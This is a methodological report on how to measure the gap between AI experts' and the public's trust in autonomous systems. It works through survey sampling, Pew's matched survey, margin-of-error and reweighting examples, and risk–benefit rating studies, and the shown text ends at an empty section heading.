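# Public and expert trust in autonomous machines: measuring the gap and testing design-led ways to bridge it

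## What is being compared: trust, experts and the public

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human direction, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or software that recommends videos. People who build or study these systems tend to think better of them than the public does. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that 9% of the AI researchers they surveyed believed the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of respondents in an official survey of the UK public. Psychologists, sociologists, designers and pollsters all study this difference, often called the "trust gap", and some try to close it.

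The term "trust gap" is used loosely. Asking people whether AI does more good than harm measures their general attitude, and someone can answer positively but still refuse to ride in a driverless car. Anyone measuring a trust gap, or judging a claim to have narrowed one, first has to define trust and decide who counts as an expert and who represents the public.

### Why the gap became a research subject

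Much of the UK work began with the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which grew out of a "Big Ideas" initiative at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public funder of engineering research. EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), provided £33 million. Sarvapali Ramchurn led a central Hub at the University of Southampton, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. The programme also included six research projects at other universities, which UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists as functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, verifiability, security and trust.

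The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the aim as making autonomous systems "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. Engineers can make a machine safer without anybody noticing, and advertising can raise trust in a machine that hasn't changed. The funders wanted both, partly for economic reasons. Anna Angus-Smyth, EPSRC's head of artificial intelligence and robotics, expected more trustworthy systems to meet fewer barriers to adoption.

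Some researchers criticise that motive. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that readers can easily take research on what raises trust as guidance for making systems more trusted, whether or not that trust is warranted. O'Donovan and colleagues point to an older habit among scientists and policymakers of attributing public mistrust to ignorance (the "deficit model"), and regard that explanation as flawed.

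King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* gives the Hub's budget as £11.7 million, including £4 million for small "pump-priming" projects. One of these was "Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)". According to Horizon's *Trust Me?*, the project team started from a "significant gap between expert and public understandings" of autonomous systems. UKRI has since invested £31 million in Responsible AI UK, a consortium that Ramchurn also leads, The Herald reported.

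### Five terms and one taxi

Suppose a woman leaves a party at two in the morning and a driverless taxi pulls up. Five things affect what happens next.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The qualities of a system or organisation that make depending on it justified, whether or not anyone does | Does the car drive safely, and does the company behave responsibly when it fails? |
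| Trust | Willingness to depend on a system, or on the people behind it, when something could go wrong | Is she willing to put herself in its hands? |
| Reliance | The act of depending on the system, which an observer can record | Does she get in? |
| Acceptance | Agreement that the system should be in use, by oneself or by others | Does she want the city to license these taxis? |
| General attitude | An overall favourable or unfavourable view of the technology | Does she think driverless cars are a good thing? |

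A passenger may have a favourable attitude to driverless cars, believing that they will save lives overall, but still be nervous of the one in front of her and have little trust in it. She may trust the company even less with a record of where she lives. She gets in anyway because the last train has gone, and for that journey she relies on the car completely. A week later she writes to the council asking it to license no more driverless cars, so she does not accept them, although the car has been equally trustworthy throughout.

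Polls similarly show that people's willingness to use driverless taxis can differ from their trust in, or opinion of, the companies that run them. YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA) in June 2026. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 29% supported the use of driverless taxis in London and 42% opposed it. While 29% said they were likely to use one, only 17% would trust the companies to collect and analyse their personal data, so at least 12% were likely to use one but did not express that trust. In the United States, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) records that Americans' impression of Waymo, the biggest name in driverless taxis there, fell during 2026, while their willingness to consider using it rose.

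Separate questions are necessary for telling belief, trust and intention apart, but they are not always sufficient. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey of travellers about working driverless taxis, had separate items for safety, willingness to commute in them and trust in the technology's reliability, and about 66% of respondents agreed with each. Belief, trust and intention may move together once the taxis are running, or respondents may have carried one favourable feeling from item to item.

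Psychologists usually describe a chain in which people form an impression of a system's qualities ("perceived trustworthiness"), the impression feeds an attitude of trust, and the attitude leads to behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe mismatches between trust and behaviour in both directions. Some people report trusting an AI system but never use it. In one cross-cultural experiment, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction for decision tools, treating trust as a perception and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone who distrusts a system may have no choice about relying on it, so ridership figures are poor evidence of trust.

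Philosophers raise the more basic objection that nobody can trust a machine at all. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarises a common view on which trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. We rely on a chair without thinking that it owes us anything. If this is right, the passenger relies on the car and trusts, or distrusts, the people who made it. Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right, how people actually treat machines is a separate question. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". A survey doesn't have to settle this dispute as long as its questions specify who or what is being trusted.

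### Four different gaps

If a vehicle engineer rates their trust in driverless taxis at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a passenger rates theirs at 4, the four-point difference is a gap in level, which is what most headlines report. Low scores need careful interpretation because they can reflect either a lack of trust or active distrust. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) argues that distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it involves expecting harm and makes people vigilant. A passenger who has never thought about driverless taxis and one who is sure they will hurt her might both answer 2.

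The engineer may also have been thinking of the braking system, while the passenger was thinking of the company or whoever is supposed to inspect it. They would then differ in what they trust, even if their scores were identical. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts are not interchangeable, and cites research in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI under some conditions. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Danes have high trust in public institutions but more moderate and conditional trust in AI. Surveys can separate these by asking about each one, as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does for government, AI companies and the technology. Trust also depends on the task. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340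 people worldwide who trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources, and suggest replacing "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?"

Experts and the public may also mean different things by "trust". Morris, Siegel and Kelly (2020), in *Towards a Policy-as-a-Service Framework*, note that different disciplines read it as risk, predictability, robustness, safety or accountability. Engineers often use a proxy they can count, such as accidents or driver interventions per mile. Passengers may mean something these counts don't measure. In a poll of Britons, The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, 69% wanted clarity about how to reach a human after an incident and 59% were concerned about liability and responsibility. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust (the machine will do the job) from moral trust (the machine, or whoever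 stands behind it, is honest and means well), and several widely used questionnaires add the two into one score. If the engineer's 8 is about performance and the passenger's 4 is about accountability, the difference between the scores has no clear meaning.

The last comparison, the gap in fit, is between each person's trust and the evidence of how trustworthy the system is. Trust that matches the system's trustworthiness is called calibrated trust. Experts' trust is not necessarily better calibrated than passengers' trust. Waymo advertises 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance in the US cities where it operates, while in the Harris Poll UK survey 49% of Britons thought driverless taxis would be less safe than ordinary ones and 28% thought them safer. This is only limited evidence that the British public trusts driverless taxis too little, because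 the crash figure is the company's own, comes from American streets and covers one kind of harm. In the GLA poll, the worry Londoners named most often, at 48%, was how the vehicle would cope with unexpected situations such as emergencies, which an average crash rate only partly addresses.

Experts' trust needs the same check, but researchers have checked it far less often than lay people's. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI.

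### Who counts as an expert

No complete register of AI experts exists, so each research team compiles its own list, and the team's criteria for inclusion affect the gap it measures.

The most common way to define an expert is by publication. O’Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written papers in four AI categories of arXiv, an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. This rule is easy to check and covers people in companies as well as universities. It is also broad enough to include social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it, and 32 respondents said their job did not involve AI at all. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence* describes an even broader approach, which included both authors and presenters from 21 conferences, some of them technical and others on ethics, business,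 healthcare, finance or government.

Other studies define experts by training or employment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people who had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, so a second-year employee and a professor both counted as experts. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own expertise. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent posting of a much older survey, did this with a group its organisers had already treated as experts. Their average rating for technical work in AI was 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9, so many of them did not rate themselves as fully expert. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they also measure confidence, which may itself be related to trust.

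An engineer who works on the vehicle knows its faults better than most authors do, but her salary may depend on its success. A domain professional knows the job the machine is taking over. For diagnostic software, this is a doctor, who has seen the harm a wrong diagnosis can do; for the taxi, it might be a crash investigator. The right expert depends on the question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compared AI researchers' and the public's views on whether machines could have experiences, recommends also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists, and looking specifically at the researchers who develop the most advanced systems.

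The effect of each choice on the result is hard to predict. Including engineers with a stake in the product will probably widen a gap in the level of trust, while including ethicists and social scientists will probably narrow it. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, insiders' trust could be closer to the public's than enthusiastic users' trust is.

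Some of the gap between researchers and the public may come from differences in sex and class rather than expertise. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81% of respondents were men and 71% had doctorates. In the GLA poll, men, people aged 35 to 49 and people in the higher social grades were more likely to support driverless taxis. To account for this, a study can compare experts with members of the public of similar age, sex and education, alongside the raw comparison. Pew Research Center recruited enough female experts to compare them with male experts, and found that their views did not always align.

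### Who counts as the public

In a survey, "the public" means people sampled without regard to specialist knowledge, so the sample will, and should, include a few engineers and doctors.

The strongest method is a random sample. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, then weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population. It cannot do this for experts because nobody knows the makeup of the full expert population, so its expert figures are unweighted and describe only the people who replied. A matched comparison can therefore have a reliable estimate for the public and a rough one for experts. O'Donovan and colleagues' email survey of researchers had a response rate of 7.6%, and those who replied may think differently from those who didn't.

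Online surveys such as YouGov's for the GLA are quicker. Weighting corrects their balance of age, sex and so on, but it cannot add people who avoid online surveys. If those people are also warier of machines, the survey will understate public distrust and make the gap look smaller than it is. The bias among volunteers at a workshop or an exhibition is harder to predict. Many come because technology interests them, which would put their views nearer the experts', but others, such as taxi drivers, come because it could affect their jobs, which may make them warier.

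Where people live and what they have experienced also affect the comparison. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of people who had taken such a ride felt very or extremely comfortable with the idea, but only 5% of people who hadn't taken one felt the same. Some of the riders were presumably comfortable before their first ride. Even so, the public in a city with many driverless taxis is a different comparison group from the public in a town with none. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries, surveyed in 2024, with members of the UK public, surveyed in 2023. They caution against reading the comparison too precisely, though UK-based researchers differed little from the other researchers. Pew avoided this mismatch in location by surveying only experts who live in the United States.

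## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

A matched survey asks experts and the public identically worded questions at about the same time. Comparing separate polls is riskier, because any difference may come from the wording, the date or the choice of answers. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a large matched survey that Pew Research Center ran in 2024, and describes its methods in enough detail for others to copy or criticise them.

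### How to run one

Each group needs a sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw respondents. Researchers who build their own list of experts should report the rule for inclusion, how many names the list held, how many of those people they could reach and how many replied. Pew listed 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. McClain and colleagues found email addresses for 7,933 of them, then used two screening questions to confirm that each respondent lived in the country and did work related to AI.

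The first 600 invitations to experts, sent in August 2024, produced very few completed questionnaires, so the team waited until the academic year had started and rewrote the invitation. It then offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people, and included the card in the full survey after seeing the results. In total, 1,013 experts took part, a response rate of 12%.

To compare experts with the public, a survey has to match the answer options, their order, the "not sure" option and any opening definition, as well as the question wording. Pew matched most of these, but its public questionnaire opened with a one-sentence description of AI, and the published expert questions begin without one. Its two questions about how often people interact with AI also look alike but ask about different people. Pew asked members of the public about themselves, and 27% answered several times a day or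 more. It asked experts about people in the United States, and 79% gave that answer. The gap between these figures does not measure a difference of opinion on the same question, because members of the public reported their own behavior and experts guessed about other people's.

Both groups should answer in the same weeks, because opinion can shift between surveys. Pew surveyed the public from 12 to 18 August 2024, but its expert survey ran until 31 October, and most of the expert invitations went out on 3 October. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of the change may be sampling noise, and favourability is a general attitude rather than trust, but a shift of four to six points in a month is as large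 as some of the differences between experts and the public.

Pew could weight only the public's answers. For the experts, the next best option was to publish who replied and how each subgroup answered, so that readers could reweight the results themselves. Of Pew's experts, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university, 21% worked at a private company, 40% were students and 40% were under 30. An "AI expert" in this survey is therefore often a young academic, whose views may differ from those of someone who builds driverless cars.

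### What Pew found

Pew's broadest question was about the effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Of the 1,013 experts, 56% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the 5,410 members of the public. The table lists this result and nine others.

| Share of each group who said that | Experts | Public | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
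| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% | +2 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | +36 |
| AI will one day reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions | 51% | 13% | +38 |
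| They have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | −9 |
| They have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% | +2 |

The size of a gap depends partly on how researchers summarise the answers. On the 20-year question, 35% of the public and 15% of experts expected a negative effect, a gap of 20 points. Some pollsters prefer a net score, which subtracts negative answers from positive ones. On that measure, experts score +41 and the public −18, a gap of 59 points. Anyone comparing gaps across studies needs to check which calculation each study used.

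Experts were more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on elections. Among experts, 61% thought AI would harm elections, compared with 50% of the public, and hardly anyone in either group expected it to be good for them. Pew followed up with 30 interviews of about half an hour each, in which experts named data privacy and misinformation among their worries. It chose men and women from a range of racial groups, partly because the survey had too few Black and Hispanic experts to analyse separately. The interviews help to explain experts' reasoning but cannot show how common each worry is.

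### The questions closest to trust

Most of these questions measure optimism rather than trust. Researchers in this field often discuss trust without measuring it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that they used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only around 10% focused specifically on trust.

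The last four rows of the table come closer. Two ask about confidence in institutions, and the groups nearly agree on these. A majority of each has little or no confidence in either the government or companies. Similar shares of the two groups also want more control over AI, but this is a weaker sign of distrust, since a passenger who trusts a driverless taxi may still want a stop button.

Experts were far more likely than the public to think AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Among experts, 51% thought it would and 33% thought it wouldn't, compared with 13% and 63% of the public. The gap is almost as wide as the one in optimism. This is the only question in the survey about respondents' own trust in AI, but it is an imperfect measure, since a "no" could mean that a respondent doubts AI will ever be good enough or that they would never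 let a machine make such decisions, however good it was.

The apparent agreement on control depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. On that question, 26% of the public were unsure, compared with 4% of experts. Among those who gave a definite answer, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control, so a 2-point lead for experts becomes a 14-point lead for the public. Excluding unsure answers also widens the gap in low confidence from 4 points to about 9 for companies, and from 9 to about 13 for the government. Excluding them isn't automatically better, since being unsure whether to trust a company is a reasonable response. Studies should report the results both ways.

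The near-agreement about companies also depends on who counted as an expert. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, almost exactly the public's figure. The share was 39% for experts at private companies, or 20 points below the public's. Because academics outnumbered company employees by about three to one in Pew's sample, the combined figure is close to the academics'. A survey that recruited mainly from industry would probably have found a large trust gap on this question.

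Small changes in what a question asks can also affect how far experts and the public differ. Pew found that 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it doing too much. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* put a related question to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should immediately regulate AI systems that have experiences, while the researchers split, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. The narrower subject may account for some of the contrast. People can also worry that a government will do too little and still oppose a particular law now.

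### Worked example: how certain is the 39-point gap?

Pew gives a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points for the public and 3.1 points for experts, both at the usual 95% level of confidence. To find the margin for the difference between two independent samples, square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.6² + 3.1²) = √(2.6 + 9.6) ≈ 3.5

The gap is therefore 39 points, give or take 3.5. By the same rule, the 9-point difference in confidence in the government is clearly larger than sampling error, the 4-point difference for companies is only just larger, and the 2-point difference on control is too small to distinguish from zero. Pew asked only half of each group about jobs, medical care and elections, so those gaps are less certain.

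Money is better spent on surveying more experts than on enlarging the public sample. The expert sample contributes 9.6 of the 12.2 under the square root, or nearly four-fifths, so a larger public sample would barely reduce the margin of error. With a public sample like Pew's, a team would need about 430 experts for a margin of 5 points. At a response rate of 12%, it would have to invite about 3,600.

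These calculations treat the 1,013 experts as a random sample of a larger population, but Pew wrote to everyone on its list whom it could reach, and the people who replied chose to do so. About 567 of them expected a positive effect. The share of the whole list expecting one could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the eligible people who didn't take part expected it, to 95%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but enthusiasts may well have been keener to answer. If 40% of the nonparticipants expected a positive effect, the figure for the whole list would be about 42%, and the gap would shrink from 39 points to 25, well outside the calculated range.

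The public sample is open to a similar objection. Its response rate was 91% among panel members, but only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, which is lower than the experts' rate. Weighting partly protects the public estimate, but it cannot correct for a general suspicion of surveys and new technology.

The 3.5-point margin of error applies only to experts in the sampling frame. An engineer at a car company who never speaks at conferences could not have been selected, nor could a roboticist in Seoul. Their views might be close to those of Pew's experts, but finding out would require a survey drawn from a different list.

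### Worked example: equal numbers of men and women

Men outnumbered women by more than three to one among Pew's experts, and male experts were much more optimistic. Pew published separate results for men and women, so readers can recalculate the gap for an expert group with equal numbers of each. Giving each sex half the weight makes the expert figure (63 + 36) ÷ 2 = 49.5.

| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Men | Women | As published | Equal numbers |
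|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 63% | 36% | 56% | 49.5% |
| Public | 22% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| Difference (points) | 41 | 24 | 39 | 32.5 |

The gap falls by about a sixth, from 39 points to 32.5. Female experts and women in general still differ by 24 points. The new figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, slightly wider than the old one's, because half of the expert estimate now rests on only about 213 women.

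Giving male and female experts equal weight cuts the gap between experts and the public in willingness to trust AI with important decisions from 38 points to about 30, but it widens the gap in wanting more control over AI from 2 points to 5.5. Female experts were more likely than male experts to want more control (67% against 54%), so equal weighting raises the experts' figure to 60.5%.

If Pew's list reflects the make-up of the field, the 39-point gap is the difference between the public and the experts they are likely to encounter, most of whom are men. The adjusted gap of 32.5 points estimates how much of the difference would remain without the gender imbalance. The adjusted gap still can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the women in the sample may differ from the men in other ways. If female experts more often came from conferences on ethics or social science, for example,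 giving women more weight would also give those subjects more weight. Separating the effects of gender and field would require results for men and women within each field.

### Matched surveys before and after Pew

An earlier comparison, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021), asked about trust more directly. It surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and compared their answers with a 2018 survey of the American public. These researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in national militaries. The public placed the US military among the institutions it trusted most to develop AI. Experts were therefore more distrustful of the military than the public was, a difference that a single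 score for "trust in AI" would have hidden. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of the direction such gaps can take than of current attitudes.

The most recent comparison, Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), is much smaller, covering 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 and published in November 2026. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public gave a favourable answer. Both figures are lower than Pew's, and the 23-point gap is narrower.

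Loakman and Lin's survey differs too much from Pew's to show that experts became less optimistic between 2024 and 2025. It asked about society over roughly the next 10 years, while Pew asked about the United States over 20. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, although the researchers found no significant difference between them and the other public respondents. Even if both groups had been random samples, the small number of practitioners would give the 23-point gap a margin of error of about 11 points.

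Loakman and Lin argue that Pew's reliance on members of a survey panel introduces a substantial response bias. Panel members may well differ from other people, but Pew invited them at random and weighted their answers, and neither safeguard applies to Loakman and Lin's open link on Reddit. The main advantage of their smaller study is that it includes people outside the United States. It also excluded practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Other studies could use this simple check, although self-ratings reflect confidence as well as knowledge.

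Loakman and Lin compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses the order of people's answers instead of a cut-off between "favourable" and "unfavourable". From their published statistic, we can calculate that a randomly chosen practitioner would give a more favourable long-term answer than a randomly chosen member of the public about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups had identical views, the figure would be 50%. The same calculation on Pew's 20-year question, leaving out the unsure, gives about 74%. This measure complements the gap in percentages by showing that the groups overlap, with many members of the public more optimistic than many experts.

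Loakman and Lin did not ask about trust. Their closest question was whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit consent, which 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public favoured. The researchers note that practitioners may have a financial interest in the answer, which is a reason to ask experts in any matched survey whether their income depends on the technology.

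### Driverless cars

Pollsters often ask the public about driverless cars, as YouGov and the GLA have done, but few surveys put the same questions to people who design, test or regulate the vehicles. Only 10 of the 251 publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed were about autonomous vehicles. That count understates the research on public attitudes to them, because they searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", terms that a study of driverless cars may not use.

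One question in the Pew survey comes closest to a matched result. Pew asked whether AI today would do better or worse than people whose job is to drive someone from one place to another. Among experts, 51% thought AI would do better and 26% worse. Among the public, 19% thought better, 37% thought worse and 23% were unsure. Excluding respondents who were unsure narrows the gap in the share answering "better" from 32 points to 29.

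This question measures a belief about performance rather than trust, and it dates from 2024. Most of Pew's AI experts probably had no special knowledge of vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about trust among people who do.

Confidence in the machines can also make people more pessimistic about their effects. Pew found that 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. That makes sense if experts are more convinced that driverless trucks will work. Experts might therefore be more negative than the public when asked whether driverless vehicles will be good for drivers.

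To fill this gap, researchers could ask vehicle engineers, crash investigators and transport regulators the exact questions from the GLA's poll of Londoners, and report each profession's answers separately. They would also need to poll a new sample of the public in the same month, since opinion may have changed since June 2026.

### Public trust in 2026

More recent figures exist for the public than for experts. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans directly in February 2026 how much they trusted AI, 58% said not much or not at all, and about 35% said at least a fair amount. At the time, 63% had used AI and 23% used it regularly, so many people had tried AI but did not trust it.

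AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,036 American adults in July and August 2026 and found that 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from AI chatbots and search tools was reliable and factual. Confidence had improved somewhat since 2024, and daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11%. Still, 52% expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, while 14% expected more good than harm.

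Trust in AI's makers is low as well. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which included both of the earlier questions about confidence in institutions. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024. In Britain, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people were not fans of the biggest AI firms. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described a similar wariness on both sides of the Atlantic, including towards the executives who promote the technology.

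The share of respondents with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose over the same period, from 62% in August 2024 to 67% in February 2026. The change probably has a lot to do with party politics. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. By 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack it, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Answers to this question therefore reflect trust in whoever is governing as well as views about AI, so a study that uses it should record the party of all its respondents, including experts.

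The latest expert figures are older than the latest public ones. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, compares experts with the public using the percentages Pew collected in 2024. Combining those expert figures with newer public ones would be less reliable. The share with low confidence in the government was 67% among the public in 2026 and 53% among experts in 2024. That 14-point gap is larger than the earlier 9-point gap only because it uses a newer figure for the public. Experts may have lost just as much confidence since 2024, in which case the gap has not widened.

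## Comparing how experts and the public weigh risks against benefits

The experts Pew surveyed were far more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States, but a single question cannot show why. The public may see more danger in AI than experts do, or less benefit. Or both groups may see the same dangers and benefits, with the public giving the dangers more weight. Psychologists use the psychometric method to distinguish between these explanations.

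### How the method works

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues developed the method in the 1970s to find out why people accept some hazards and not others. Participants use numerical scales to rate the risk and benefit of hazards such as nuclear power and motor vehicles. They often also rate qualities such as how new each hazard is or how far people can control it. People tend to give higher risk ratings to hazards they see as new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic.

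To apply the method to AI, researchers ask people to rate scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how good or bad it would be if the scenario came true. They then model overall value as a weighted sum:

value = baseline + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

Regression, a statistical technique, finds the baseline and weights that best predict each group's value ratings. If the risk weight is −0.4, someone who rates the risk 10 points higher than another person but sees the same benefit will, on average, rate the value 4 points lower. The weights don't show that people consciously calculate value this way, since someone who simply dislikes AI may rate its risks high and its benefits low to match.

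### Seventy-one scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity", and gave each person 15 of them at random to rate. The risk question was about risk to the respondent personally. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

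| Average rating over all scenarios | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 | +12.5 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but even their average value rating was slightly below zero. The averages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose, and a list with fewer catastrophes would have produced higher value ratings from both groups. The differences between the groups are therefore more informative than the averages themselves.

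The two groups' formulas also differ:

| | Baseline | Risk weight | Benefit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −10.1 | −0.195 | 0.623 |
| Public | −3.6 | −0.361 | 0.703 |

Experts give benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gives it about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more than the public does.

### Worked example: the same risk, a different value

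The two groups gave almost the same risk rating to the statement that AI "makes independent decisions that affect our lives": 50.0 for experts and 52.8 for the public. They disagreed about the benefit, which experts rated at 19.4 and the public at −10.4. The formulas give:

Experts: −10.1 − (0.195 × 50.0) + (0.623 × 19.4) ≈ −7.8

Public: −3.6 − (0.361 × 52.8) + (0.703 × −10.4) ≈ −30.0

The formulas' predictions are close to the actual value ratings of −5.6 and −28.7. For two groups that agree on the risk, the formulas predict a gap of about 22 points in value ratings.

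Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −26.9, only 3 points higher than with the public's own formula. Those 3 points are the part of the gap that comes from the weights. The other 19 come from the different ratings, nearly all of them from the disagreement about benefit.

Across all 71 scenarios, the difference between the formulas matters even less. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives a value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave. Experts put less weight on risk, but their lower baseline cancels this out. The average gap in value therefore comes from differences in the ratings, roughly three-quarters from benefit and the rest from risk.

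The finding that experts give risk less weight than the public does also depends on the method of analysis. The weights above come from comparing individuals. When Brauner and colleagues instead compared the average ratings of the 71 scenarios, the risk weights were nearly equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. Experts saw more benefit under either method. A campaign that only reassured the public about risk would therefore leave most of this gap in place, assuming that the ratings drive people's overall judgement rather than the reverse.

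### Where the groups differ most and least

Experts and the public largely agree on which uses of AI are better than others. The correlation between their value ratings across the 71 scenarios is 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the pattern. The two groups differ much more on some scenarios than on others.

| Within ten years, AI… | Experts' value | Public's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
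| acts according to moral concepts | +46.3 | −13.6 | +59.9 |
| makes our society more sustainable | +66.7 | +8.3 | +58.4 |
| decides on medical treatments | +38.5 | −15.1 | +53.6 |
| independently drives automobiles | +50.0 | +3.6 | +46.4 |
| controls what messages we receive | −40.0 | −40.7 | +0.7 |
| controls our search for partners | −16.7 | −16.3 | −0.4 |
| destroys humanity | −80.8 | −43.4 | −37.4 |
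| divides society | −78.1 | −40.1 | −38.0 |

Experts were more negative than the public about the worst outcomes. Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative about AI destroying humanity and dividing society, but their published averages show the opposite. It seems more likely that some members of the public gave middling answers to everything than that the public minds extinction less than experts do. Such answers would pull the public's averages towards zero on good and bad scenarios alike, so part of the gap on the good scenarios would also reflect how people use rating scales.

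Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each scenario. This makes the expert average for each scenario uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. The largest gaps between experts and the public are too big to be sampling error, but their exact order is unreliable. The two groups could also differ moderately about partners and messages, where their averages almost match.

The public and experts disagreed widely about the risk of driverless cars. The public rated it at +36.1 and experts at −11.1, although the public thought the cars slightly more likely to arrive within ten years than experts did. The experts' formula predicts a value of about 26 for driverless cars, but experts gave 50, so the weights are only a rough guide to any one technology.

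### How safe a driverless car has to be

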